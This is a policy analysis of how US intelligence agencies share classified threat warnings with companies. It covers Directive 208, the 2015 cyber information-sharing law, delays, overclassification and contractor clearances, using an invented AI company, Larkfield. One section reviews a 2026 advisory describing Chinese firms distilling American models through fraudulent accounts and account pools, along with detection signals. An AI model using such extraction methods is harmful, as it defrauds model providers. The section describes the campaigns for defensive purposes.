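A report is easier to release if its author planned for release. ODNI's 2017 Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, asks analysts to do this. It ranks five principles, and the first is to know the customer, including what they need, how soon they need it, and what level of classified material they can receive. The others cover the quality of the analysis, reuse by other readers, making products easy to find, and transparency.

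The most useful instruction for a company is that analysts should use the least classified version when similar information of similar credibility is available at several classification levels. If a security firm had published evidence that hackers were breaking into FarDesk, an analyst could cite it and keep that part of the Larkfield report unclassified. US officials used the same approach before the invasion of Ukraine, when they released commercial satellite photographs instead of secret ones.

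Directive 208 also requires a sanitized version to match the original in its facts, judgments and level of confidence. The writer of the unclassified text about Larkfield can leave out the company's name, but can't change "have entered" to "may be targeting" to sound more cautious. A company that reads "may" could reasonably put off an expensive investigation. But the rule still allows a warning so general that nobody knows whom it concerns.

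Companies are also a lower priority than allies. Under the directive, agencies should, where appropriate, prioritize sharing analysis with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They should share it with private companies "when authorized by law and policy". The directive applies to analysis meant for readers outside the agency that wrote it, so it may not help with a raw intercept that nobody has yet written up as analysis.

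Agencies also need people to do the rewriting. According to Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024), agencies were training a team to downgrade intelligence for companies and building a library of cleared products. In a January 2025 directive, *Strengthen, Expand, and Diversify Intelligence Community Engagements*, ODNI told agencies to use products written under Directives 208 and 209 with companies and to have declassification staff speed up clearance. A library suits general warnings about remote-access software better than a report on one company, which has to be cleared separately.

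### What the 2015 law requires

The US Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, requires the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the secretaries of defense and homeland security to issue procedures for the timely sharing of cyber threat information. The procedures must cover sharing classified indicators with company representatives who have the right clearances, and sharing information that "may be declassified" at an unclassified level.

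But the act doesn't require agencies to declassify anything. The procedures must be consistent with protecting sources and methods, and the US Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves each agency's power to protect classified information unchanged. In the 2016 procedures, ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ "encouraged" agencies to downgrade, declassify or sanitize information, or to use tearlines, and confirmed that originators keep authority over classification decisions. The NSA could therefore keep all three addresses in the Larkfield example classified without breaking this law.

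The act also doesn't entitle a company to a warning. Giving an indicator to one company creates no "right or benefit to similar information" for that company or any other, according to the US Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government*. If the government gave a rival the addresses in the Larkfield case, Larkfield couldn't use the act to demand them too.

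The 2016 procedures direct agencies to notify any organization they know or reasonably expect to be affected by malicious cyber activity, whether or not it is critical infrastructure. Officials can still make a "No Notify" decision because of an "operational equity concern", which presumably includes the risk to a source or an ongoing operation, or because they lack the resources or a secure way to communicate. Under the procedures, they must record their reasons but don't have to tell the company. Congress also asked for a report on whether agencies had properly classified their indicators, and later audits examined this too.

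The act is better suited to warnings about hacking than to warnings about recruitment. An internet address is clearly an indicator, but the name of an engineer whom a foreign service has approached does not fit the term well. Before sharing an indicator, agencies must also remove personal information they know is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat.

Congress originally let the act run until September 30, 2025, and has since extended it for short periods. The February 2026 extension changed the expiry date but not the substance (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). A later stopgap moved the date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge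 Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On December 8, the House introduced a bill to fund the government through March 19 that would also extend the act (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

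If the act lapsed, agencies could still downgrade reports and write tearlines, because those powers come from the executive order on classification and the intelligence directives. But companies would lose legal protections for sharing threat data, including limits on their liability. Their lawyers might then hesitate to let them send the FBI the suspicious addresses that could lead it to a classified report.

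## How late do warnings arrive, and how much usable detail is left in them?

A warning can fail because it arrives after the hackers have moved on, or because it omits details the company needs to find them. Agencies need time to clear each detail for release, but a company that receives fewer details needs more time to search.

### Where the time goes

The delay begins before anyone thinks of warning a company. An agency has to translate or decode what it collected, judge whether it is credible and write a report. The report then has to reach an official who realizes that a company could use it and asks the agency for a version to pass on. The agency works out what each detail would reveal, as does any other agency or ally that supplied some of the details. For a public advisory, all the agencies that sign it must also agree on the wording.

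Some of the delay is technical. In the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, the Commerce and Justice departments said they couldn't use indicators from classified sources to protect their unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer the data. At the Defense Department, a firewall blocked sensitive but unclassified indicators after a software update, and staff passed them on by hand from May 2023 to January 2024.

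The joint report doesn't measure how long each step takes, but the invented Larkfield case can show how the steps add up. The NSA intercepted the message on March 3, and the hackers expected to reach the model weights by March 31. Suppose the NSA issues its report after three days, and an FBI agent who knows Larkfield reads it two days later and asks for wording to pass on. The NSA answers in one day if the request is urgent and seven if it is routine. The FBI then takes a day to deliver it. A specific note, which names the contractor and gives the two addresses already used, takes five days longer because an ally has to approve the addresses.

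Larkfield needs half a day to check each of its 40 contractors. It knows where to start if it has the specific note, but with the general text it has to check them in no particular order.

| Text and request | Arrives | Larkfield finds the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| General, urgent | March 10 | By March 30, on average around March 20 |
| Specific, urgent | March 15 | March 15 |
| General, routine | March 16 | By April 5, on average around March 26 |
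| Specific, routine | March 21 | March 21 |

With these numbers, the specific note is worth waiting for if it takes less than about ten extra days. Sending both notes would be better still, because by the time the specific one arrived on March 15, Larkfield would have checked ten contractors and had a one-in-four chance of already finding the hackers. But none of these margins is large. If the NSA refused a routine request for the specific note and the FBI spent ten days on a successful appeal, the note would arrive on March 31.

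### Why an internet address goes stale before a habit does

Hackers can cheaply replace an internet address by renting another server or routing their traffic through another hacked home router. The old address then becomes harmless again, so a company that blocks it a month later may only be blocking an innocent household. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps organizations defend their networks, listed an allied advisory on this problem in April 2026, *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices*. Hackers can also give a malicious file a new fingerprint by changing a single character in it.

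A group's habits are harder to change. A group that always enters through contractors' accounts has staff who know how to do that, tools built for it and perhaps a stock of stolen passwords. It can learn another way in, but that takes much more work than renting a server.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly state hackers' indicators expire, and the rate must vary widely between groups. But even moderate turnover can soon make most of a list of addresses out of date. If a group replaced a fifth of its addresses every week, only about 7% of a list would still be in use after twelve weeks. If the group had a 2% chance each week of giving up a particular habit, it would have about a 78% chance of still having it after twelve weeks.

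An expired address can still help a company look for past intrusions. The US Treasury's security center imports indicators into a tool that searches old records for matches. This may be why agencies publish indicators that look too old to be useful. In May 2025 the FBI and CISA issued an advisory on LummaC2, a criminal program for stealing information, with indicators going back to November 2023, according to *CISA Warns of New Threats Targeting US Industrial Sector*. A company could use the oldest ones only to discover a past theft, and only if it had kept its logs for 18 months.

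### Which details are worth the risk

The details in a warning differ in how much they help a defender and in how much they reveal about the source.

| Detail | How it helps a defender | How it can expose the source |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Software can search for them or block them at once, though they expire quickly | Very little if they already appear in the victim's logs; a lot if the hackers have not used them yet |
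| Techniques | They stay useful for months or years, but staff have to design searches and sort out false alarms | Usually little, because many victims see the same methods |
| Targets | The right company knows that it has to act, and perhaps which system or person to check | A lot, because the hackers learn that someone has discovered this operation |
| Timing | Past dates shorten a search of the logs; future dates set a deadline | Past dates may point to one message; few people know future plans |
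| Attribution | It does little to block an attack, but helps executives judge how determined the attacker is | Little for a country that everyone already suspects; a lot for a named unit or officer |

Describing spying techniques is the best way for an agency to warn many companies and protect its source, so an agency that follows its incentives will tend to publish descriptions that apply to everyone. These are useful, but a busy security team can put off acting on them because nothing in them is about its own company.

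### What auditors found

In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how cyber threat information is shared. Of 21 entities involved in this sharing, 13 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem, 10 named a lack of timeliness, and 9 named a lack of actionable information.

Secrecy was a common complaint, but the tally shows only how many entities raised each problem, so an entity that lost one useful report counts the same as one that never received any. The largest category also combines classified information with information that is merely sensitive, which makes it unclear how many of the thirteen were complaining about classification. And we can't tell from a complaint about late warnings whether the agencies were slow to release what they knew or slow to learn it.

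The inspectors general's joint report is more detailed and generally more favorable. The 2015 law on cyber threat information requires such a report every two years. For the latest, the inspectors general of six departments and of the intelligence community examined their own agencies, mostly between January and August 2025. They interviewed officials and, where they thought it necessary, tested examples of shared information. They concluded that agencies had generally shared indicators with each other in a timely and adequate way, and that those that shared classified ones had classified them properly.

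These ratings don't show that companies receive warnings quickly or in a form they can use. The inspectors general counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning that spent two months in a necessary review could qualify. The timeliness ratings also cover only sharing among federal agencies, which have cleared staff and classified networks, and not delivery to companies. "Properly classified" means that officials applied the right label under the existing rules, which may themselves demand too much secrecy. A correctly labeled report can still be useless to a company that isn't allowed to read it.

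The Treasury's security center said CISA's information reached it several weeks or months after the adversaries had been active. The Treasury also reported that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which "greatly reduced the actionability and operational value" of the information. When agencies did declassify it, they often sent it without any context. Without context, a reader can't tell whether an address belongs to a spy service or a spammer, or whether it still matters.

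The Defense Department also sometimes waited weeks to get enough information from other agencies to act on. Its Defense Intelligence Agency couldn't act on an inaccurate report it received in May 2023. Another Treasury office, which passes warnings to banks, said that what it received was adequate and on time. Federal agencies' experiences therefore varied widely, and it would be surprising if companies fared much better on average, though the report doesn't test this. The Treasury's complaint also doesn't establish that classification caused the delay, because CISA may have learned of the activity late.

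Unclassified indicators were plentiful. Homeland Security received about 1.05 million indicators and defensive measures through its automated sharing system in 2023 and 10.3 million in 2024. Commerce said many of the indicators it received didn't include enough information to show whether they were still relevant, and the Energy Department reported "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners. The tenfold increase in volume could make this worse.

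Very few classified indicators reached companies. The inspectors general reported that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, gave none to the private sector in 2023 or 2024, and neither did Commerce, Energy, the Treasury or ODNI. CISA stopped using them at the end of 2023 because it judged that they cost more in technology and staff than their results justified. Only parts of the Justice Department still shared them, mainly through campaigns against particular hackers and briefings for cleared partners. CISA's decision is some evidence that secret indicators are worth less than companies imagine. The decision would also make sense if the indicators were good when an agency collected them but had expired by the time they arrived.

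### A warning that arrived: the September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an unclassified advisory written for AI companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and marked it for sharing without restriction. It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024.

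| Company | When | What it took, according to the agencies | Approximate delay before the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Legal, writing and other skills from 12 listed models, to train R1 and V3 | 14 months after the end |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Software engineering, math and other skills from 18 listed models, including for Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 | 14 months after the start; no end given |
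| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and image skills from Claude and GPT-5 | 8 to 11 months |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini, for M2 | 8 to 11 months |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and multi-step tasks from Claude and GPT-5 models, for Step 4 | 5 to 8 months after the end |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 to 3 months |

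Much of this was already public. OpenAI had begun raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), and in February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defenses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had also identified what each company wanted. According to Just Security's summary of the disclosures, DeepSeek, for instance, was using Claude to grade answers for training its own model.

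Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made their accusations before the White House memo of April 23. The advisory came four and a half months after that memo and six and a half months after Anthropic's report.

The comparison is worst for the government in Alibaba's case. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on June 24 that Anthropic had described a campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The campaign was thus public within three weeks of ending, yet in September the advisory still dated Alibaba's activity to late 2025.

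The real delay may have been shorter than the public one if the agencies briefed companies privately before September. The April memo included a promise to alert them to such threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Secrecy may also have caused little of the delay. The agencies may have been waiting for White House policy, since the advisory refers to two White House memoranda, one of them on distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

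The advisory did include details that companies would have struggled to learn alone. A company can see the questions sent from suspicious accounts, but not which foreign model its answers help to train, or that the same operators are querying its rivals. The agencies linked data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi-K3. They described StepFun sharing pools of employee accounts, and central systems that choose the cheapest route to each American model and switch routes when a provider blocks one.

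Nearly all the indicators describe behavior. CyberInsider lists consumer subscriptions with the traffic of a large business, new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, and accounts shared across many internet addresses. Neither CyberInsider nor SecureWorld mentions a list of specific accounts or addresses. Such a list would have gone out of date quickly anyway. According to the agencies, MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

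Some of the detail is also wrong or confusing. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. A security team that searched only the stated period would find nothing for either model. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to copy its answers. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, for which the companies have their own evidence, but they matter because the warning is useful mainly for its detail.

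On the government's role, the agencies wrote only that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. SecureWorld noted that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies may have no such evidence, or they may be protecting it, and a company reading the advisory can't tell which. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

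The agencies recommended that model developers detect unusual use, share information with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly worsen the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The last measure could work well, because a distiller that doesn't notice will train on poor data. But the advisory is public, and it reports that the Chinese companies already test answers for this kind of tampering.

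Silent degradation also requires a company to know whom to suspect, and eSecurity Planet warned that large business customers can produce some of the same signals as distillers. Suppose distillers run 3,500 of a company's million accounts. A warning sign that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 3,150 distiller accounts and almost 10,000 honest ones. If the company acted only on accounts that a second, independent sign of the same quality also flagged, those numbers would fall to about 2,800 and 100. The second sign could be a match with another developer's suspicious accounts, so the companies have a good reason to share information. But according to SecureWorld, the advisory doesn't specify who should organize this sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

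### When an unclassified warning is enough

An advisory like this one is unusually useful against distillation. The activity goes on for months and leaves evidence in the companies' own logs, so a security team can search for the distillers' habits described in the advisory without knowing how the NSA discovered them. Cloud providers and smaller developers probably gained the most, since they may not have studied the problem as closely as Anthropic.

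Agencies can also be much quicker when the evidence comes from victims rather than spying. On August 27, 2025, CISA (2025) and its American and foreign partners released an advisory on Chinese state hackers whose activity overlaps with the group known as Salt Typhoon. It drew on investigations in several countries through July 2025, so its newest evidence was only about a month old, though some of the hacking was doubtless much older. The hackers could assume that investigators had examined the networks they broke into, so publishing the findings gave away less than publishing an intercept would have. The FBI similarly bases many of its recommendations on what its teams find when they help victims, according to the inspectors general, and several of these have concerned software flaws that the makers didn't yet know about.

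Such warnings can also be long and technical. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) runs to 36 unclassified pages. The FBI, NSA and CNMF, a US military cyber unit, published it less than two weeks before the distillation advisory.

None of this establishes how often an unclassified warning has stopped an attack. The joint report counts indicators and rates procedures, but it doesn't trace any warning to an intrusion that a company prevented. A useful audit would record when an agency first knew of a threat, when the company heard about it and what the company found. It would need records from both the agency and the company, because neither has all three pieces of information.

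## How much of this information is classified without need?

An agency could send some warnings sooner, and with more detail, if it had not classified the information. Overclassification means classifying information unnecessarily, at too high a level, or for too long. Nobody knows how common this is. Inspectors have found it in at most about 10% of the documents they sampled at any one department, while some former officials have put the share at 50% or even 90%.

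### A secret fact, or only a secret source?

Most of what a company needs from a warning isn't secret in itself, unlike the design of a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous no matter who publishes it. If a security firm announced that hackers were breaking into companies through FarDesk, the remote-access software in the invented Larkfield case, no intelligence agency would lose anything. The NSA protects the same fact only because it came from an intercept.

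The NSA has good reason to classify its original report on Larkfield, even though much of it consists of ordinary facts. But if an analyst took a sentence about FarDesk from a security firm's public blog and marked it Secret because the rest of the report was Secret, that would be overclassification.

In real cases, it is harder to tell whether classification was needed. National Intelligence University (2024) criticizes the intelligence agencies for classifying "almost anything" they receive, even when the public already knows it. Its example is the origin of COVID-19, on which the agencies released a report long after the two main explanations were public. But the public didn't know which explanation each agency favored or how confident each was, and those judgments may have rested on secret sources.

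### Why officials classify too much

Officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for releasing sensitive information, but they almost never face consequences for classifying too much. A Pentagon committee noticed this imbalance in 1956, according to *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2023), Senate testimony by a secrecy specialist at the Brennan Center for Justice. The current executive order allows agencies to punish even negligent overclassification, but Goitein found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the power to classify over it. Classifying is also quicker, because an analyst may have to check several rules before leaving a sentence unclassified.

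Markings also spread from one document to the next. Only about 1,500 officials had the power to classify new information in 2021. Everyone else who reuses classified information has to carry over its marking, which officials call derivative classification. In the 2017 fiscal year, agencies reported more than 50,000 decisions to classify new information and nearly 50 million derivative ones. At the State Department, an employee copied the classification of an earlier telegram onto a new one that contained nothing classified. Inspectors at the Transportation Department warned that markings could also spread from paragraphs that mix Secret and unclassified facts. The author must mark the whole paragraph Secret, and a later writer who borrows only the unclassified facts may keep the marking. The inspectors found no case of this.

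Agencies try to make these decisions consistent through classification guides, which list the kinds of information to classify and at what level. Goitein counts more than 2,000, some of them hundreds of pages long. Under one State Department guide, staff were to classify information about certain disputes if releasing it might "inflame emotions", which could cover almost anything about a dispute. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, checked nine guides and found eight deficient, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left the decision to the reader.

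A classification guide can also produce needless secrecy even when everyone follows it correctly. If a guide required analysts to mark every internet address taken from a hacked foreign server as Secret, they would have to mark even an address that a dozen companies already had in their logs.

### What the counts and inspections found

Official counts show how often agencies classify information, but not how often they do so needlessly, and the counts are unreliable. Inspectors at 10 of 13 agencies found problems with the figures in 2013, and those at seven still did in 2016. The State Department, for example, had reported 999 positions with the power to classify when its own lists showed 910. Agencies have published no counts for any year after 2017, and the Information Security Oversight Office said in its update for 2018 that reforming its data collection would take several years.

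The *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010) required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification programs twice, by September 2013 and September 2016. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the inspectors general's joint council (CIGIE), covers 13 agencies, where inspectors read 3,797 classified documents and interviewed or surveyed 2,742 people. In the first round, inspectors found overclassification at five agencies, found none at two, and did not address it at six. In the second round, they did not address it at nine.

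| Department and round | Sample | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, first | 220 documents | 23 misclassified or overclassified (10%); 70% had some discrepancy |
| State, first | 34 documents | 1 overclassified (3%) |
| Agency for International Development, first | 21 documents | None overclassified, but only 5 marked correctly |
| Energy, second | 232 documents and emails | 17 major errors (7%), which included overclassification and wrong declassification instructions |
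| Transportation, second | Documents from two branches | About 7.5% overclassified in one branch and 3.5% in the other |

These samples are small. Even if State's inspectors chose their 34 documents at random, one bad document is consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%.

The inspectors were also mostly checking whether officials had followed the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors* says that the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general "deliberately took a superficial view" of overclassification, as other inspectors had. One error there was a marking with one slash instead of two. Courthouse News reported that the Justice Department's inspectors found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, but a missing name or date on a form doesn't mean that the contents should be public. An inspector who compares a document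 with its classification guide won't notice if the guide requires too much secrecy. The inspectors' working definition of overclassification covered only information that was classified wrongly or too highly. It left out information kept secret for too long, which matters a great deal for internet addresses that hackers soon abandon.

The intelligence agencies had separate reviews. At the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, inspectors found classification errors in 114 of 134 documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One official with the power to classify "had almost no knowledge of his responsibilities." The error count doesn't show how many documents were classified without need, and none of these reviews measured that for reports about spying on companies.

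The much higher figures are guesses. Rodney McDaniel, a national security official under President Reagan, estimated that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, put overclassification at 50% in 2004. Goitein quotes both estimates without describing how they were made. The opening remarks at a 2016 House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2017) gave a range of "50 to 90 percent", but for material that "is not properly labeled", which is different from material classified without need. Estimates from officials who have read thousands of secret documents deserve some weight, but these officials probably remember dull cases less well than absurd ones, such as Goitein's example of a Secret page that contained only a quotation from a spy novel.

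Official advisory bodies haven't settled the matter either. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, argued at a November 2025 event that chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes the event but doesn't estimate how much information is overclassified. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2022), which Congress created to improve national cyber defense, put more of the blame on outdated procedures. It found that intelligence agencies support the government's own defenders well but lack suitable policies for helping companies defend themselves.

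If facts that agencies could safely separate from their sources count as needlessly classified, I expect the true share for warnings about spying to be well above the inspectors' figures. No published evidence shows how far above.

### Secrets that companies already had

Private security firms study many of the same hackers that the NSA does, so what they know offers a rough test of whether information needs to be classified. If they already have an indicator that the government still classifies, keeping it secret probably achieves little.

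In 2011 the Pentagon ran a trial in which about 20 defense contractors or their internet providers used classified NSA "signatures", or fingerprints of malicious code. Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* summarizes a Carnegie Mellon University study of the trial, which found that the early signatures were "stale when deployed" and in many cases stopped nothing beyond what the companies could have stopped themselves. About halfway through the trial, however, deputy defense secretary William Lynn said that it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles, in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Both accounts could be right, since the companies might have blocked many of those attempts anyway. The study found the most benefit for companies with less mature defenses.

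Duplicates like these are good evidence of needless secrecy, but the secrecy does little harm because the company already has the indicator. The harm comes from indicators that an agency could safely release and that no private firm has found, and outsiders can't count those.

Another problem appeared in December 2016, when the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a report on Russian hacking. It listed indicators linked to the break-in at the Democratic National Committee, six months after the security firm CrowdStrike had publicly blamed two Russian groups. Some of the listed addresses were harmless, according to CyberScoop's *Why businesses ignore the U.S. government’s information sharing programs*. Susan Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, suspected that officials couldn't agree on what to release and "just stripped it all out". If so, they removed the context that would have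 helped companies tell the harmless addresses from the malicious ones. The delay may have done less harm, because companies could already read CrowdStrike's findings.

Delay in releasing a warning can matter even when the flaw it describes is public. Nextgov's *Government Isn't Sharing Cyber Threats As Promised, Private Sector Says* (2017) describes an attack that relied on a common, known weakness that companies could easily have patched. A company with hundreds of patches to install would still have benefited from learning which weakness hackers were using that week.

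But secrecy can be blamed for too much. Nextgov's *Want to stop the next WannaCry?* (2017) reports that Gregory Touhill, a former federal security chief, told Congress that declassifying cyber intelligence would be the best way to face another attack like WannaCry. Two months before that attack, however, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw WannaCry used, and many victims needed to install the fix more than they needed classified intelligence.

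### Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Defenders of secrecy reply that a fact may be harmless alone but reveal a source when an adversary combines it with others. On this reasoning, Executive Order 13526 lets agencies classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the usual standards for classification.

Suppose a foreign spy service has 200 officers, one of whom secretly works for the United States. Over a year, American agencies release three facts that came from this officer. Forty officers knew the first fact, 30 knew the second and 25 knew the third, so each release alone leaves at least 25 suspects. But if knowing one fact made an officer no more or less likely to know the others, on average fewer than one innocent officer would know all three (about 200 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.125 = 0.75). The service could then identify the source almost at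 once. In practice, teammates know many of the same things, so the list would shrink more slowly.

A company that receives one of the three facts can't see this danger, and even inspectors with clearances can misjudge it. Inspectors at the Environmental Protection Agency thought parts of a scientific report were overclassified until the security office explained the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspector General Classification Reviews Due in September* (2013) says that classification is a matter of judgment, which outsiders can't simply check against an objective standard.

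The argument is sound, but it could justify keeping almost anything secret, because an official can always imagine another fact that would reveal something sensitive when combined with the one being withheld. The order requires officials to be able to describe the damage a release would cause, but, as Goitein notes, they don't have to describe it. An agency could require officials to write one sentence naming the earlier releases that would combine with the new one and saying what they would reveal together. A cleared reviewer from outside the originating office could then check that sentence, much as the inspectors did at the Environmental Protection Agency.

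Some evidence suggests that reviewing classified documents again leads to more information being released. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification. In 2021, agencies released at least part of the document in about 99% of the requests they reviewed, and an interagency panel tends to side with people who appeal. However, the released part may be very small, and requesters often want old documents whose sources no longer matter.

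### Would the proposed remedies speed up a warning?

One remedy is to write the unclassified version first. An analyst reporting on Larkfield would begin with a paragraph telling the company to check Orrin Cooling's FarDesk accounts, and put the intercept in a separate, classified paragraph. Later writers could then reuse the first paragraph without having to mark their own reports Secret. This would add time to each report, so agencies might do it only for those that concern a US company. The engineer's name would still need to be classified, because the name itself points to the source.

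Automatic downgrading would lower a report's classification after a set time. The current rules are far too slow for warning AI companies. Officials are supposed to limit classification to ten years in most cases but can choose up to 25. Even at 25 years, "automatic" declassification usually involves a review by every agency with an interest in the document. Goitein reports that some reviewers stop at the first word that must stay secret and withhold the whole document. Each year from 2010 to 2017, agencies declassified only 41% to 55% of what they reviewed.

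A twelve-week limit on classifying internet addresses would be more useful. Hackers would probably have abandoned most of the addresses by then, but companies could still search old logs for them. The limit should cover only addresses that hackers have already used against someone, since an unused one could still expose the source. Originators may already choose an event instead of a date, so they could set an address to be declassified once a security firm publishes it.

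The Solarium Commission asked for a six-month review of downgrading procedures, including faster release for certain types of intelligence. It also wanted "a bias toward action" in getting short-lived data to victims. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) judged that the government had fully implemented about 35% of all 82 of the commission's original recommendations, down from 48% a year earlier.

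Changing the incentives might do more to reduce needless classification. The 2010 law allowed cash awards for accurate classification, but none of the 13 inspectors general found that their agency had paid one, and none reported a punishment for getting it wrong. In 1994 a government commission proposed that each agency appoint an official to check samples of classified documents and identify who had made the errors, but agencies never adopted the idea. Employees can challenge a classification, but in a Pentagon survey only 135 of 1,988 people who classify documents said they had done so. Agencies have 60 days to answer a formal challenge, and companies can't challenge reports they haven't seen.

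AI could help most with the volume of records to review. The declassification board estimated in 2012 that one intelligence agency would need two million employees to manually review the data it accumulated every 18 months. According to the board's 2026 report, a research laboratory was testing AI models on real data to see which could help with declassification, and in July 2025 the CIA demonstrated several tools for speeding up its own reviews. The report gives no error rates or time savings for either. ISOO (2026) has since issued guidance on using AI with classified information.

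Error rates matter because a single mistake can expose a source. If a tool reviewed 10,000 paragraphs, 200 of which would reveal a source, and caught 99% of those 200, it would still release two. An agency might accept that risk for files from the 1970s but not for this month's intercepts. For current reports, it would be safer to have a model draft the unclassified text and compare it with everything the government has already released, which is more than any human reviewer could remember. But the model would need access to secrets from many compartments, which would make it a valuable target for spies. It also wouldn't shorten the five days Larkfield spent waiting for an ally's consent.

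## Can a company's own defenders be cleared or briefed once?

An agency can also let someone at the company read or hear the classified version of a report. That person needs either a clearance, which usually takes months, or permission to attend a single briefing, which an agency can arrange much faster. Either way, the person can't share what they learned with the colleagues who would have to search the logs.

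### Clearances for contractors

People outside government usually get a clearance by working for a company with a classified contract. The employee needs a personnel clearance, and the employer needs a facility clearance, which has little to do with a building despite its name. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruiting site, quotes a 2022 briefing by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of these cases. The agency said it looks at who owns the company and which managers control it.

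The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a company seeking clearance to be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of countering insider threats must all hold clearances. Permission to store classified material is separate, so a company without an approved room has to send its people elsewhere to read it.

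A company can't apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it for work that requires classified access. According to DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap*, reviewers check that the company needs the information to perform a classified contract. An AI company that sells to the military can meet this test, but one that does no classified work normally can't, even if foreign spies are targeting it.

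Even at a company with classified contracts, the people who guard its training systems may have no clearances, because the cleared staff probably work on government projects. Some companies put their classified work in a subsidiary, and the government decides separately whether the subsidiary and its parent are eligible for access to classified information. An FBI agent could then warn the subsidiary's security officer about an attack on the parent, but there might be nobody at the parent whom the officer is allowed to tell.

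The regulations allow a limited facility clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". An agency might use such a clearance to share intelligence with a company about one spying operation. The agency would have to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The company would still have to meet the other requirements, including clearances for its three officials.

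These clearances take too long for most warnings. *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (Kyzer, 2025) reports that, in figures for contractors up to April 2025, the time for a Secret clearance had risen from 140 to 168 days, and a Top Secret clearance took 239 to 249 days. If the head of security at the invented company Larkfield had applied for a Secret clearance on March 3, the day of the NSA's intercept, a 168-day wait would have ended on August 18. The hackers expected to reach the model weights 20 weeks before that. A Top Secret clearance would have taken until early November, and the head of security would still have needed approval for the compartment that held the original report.

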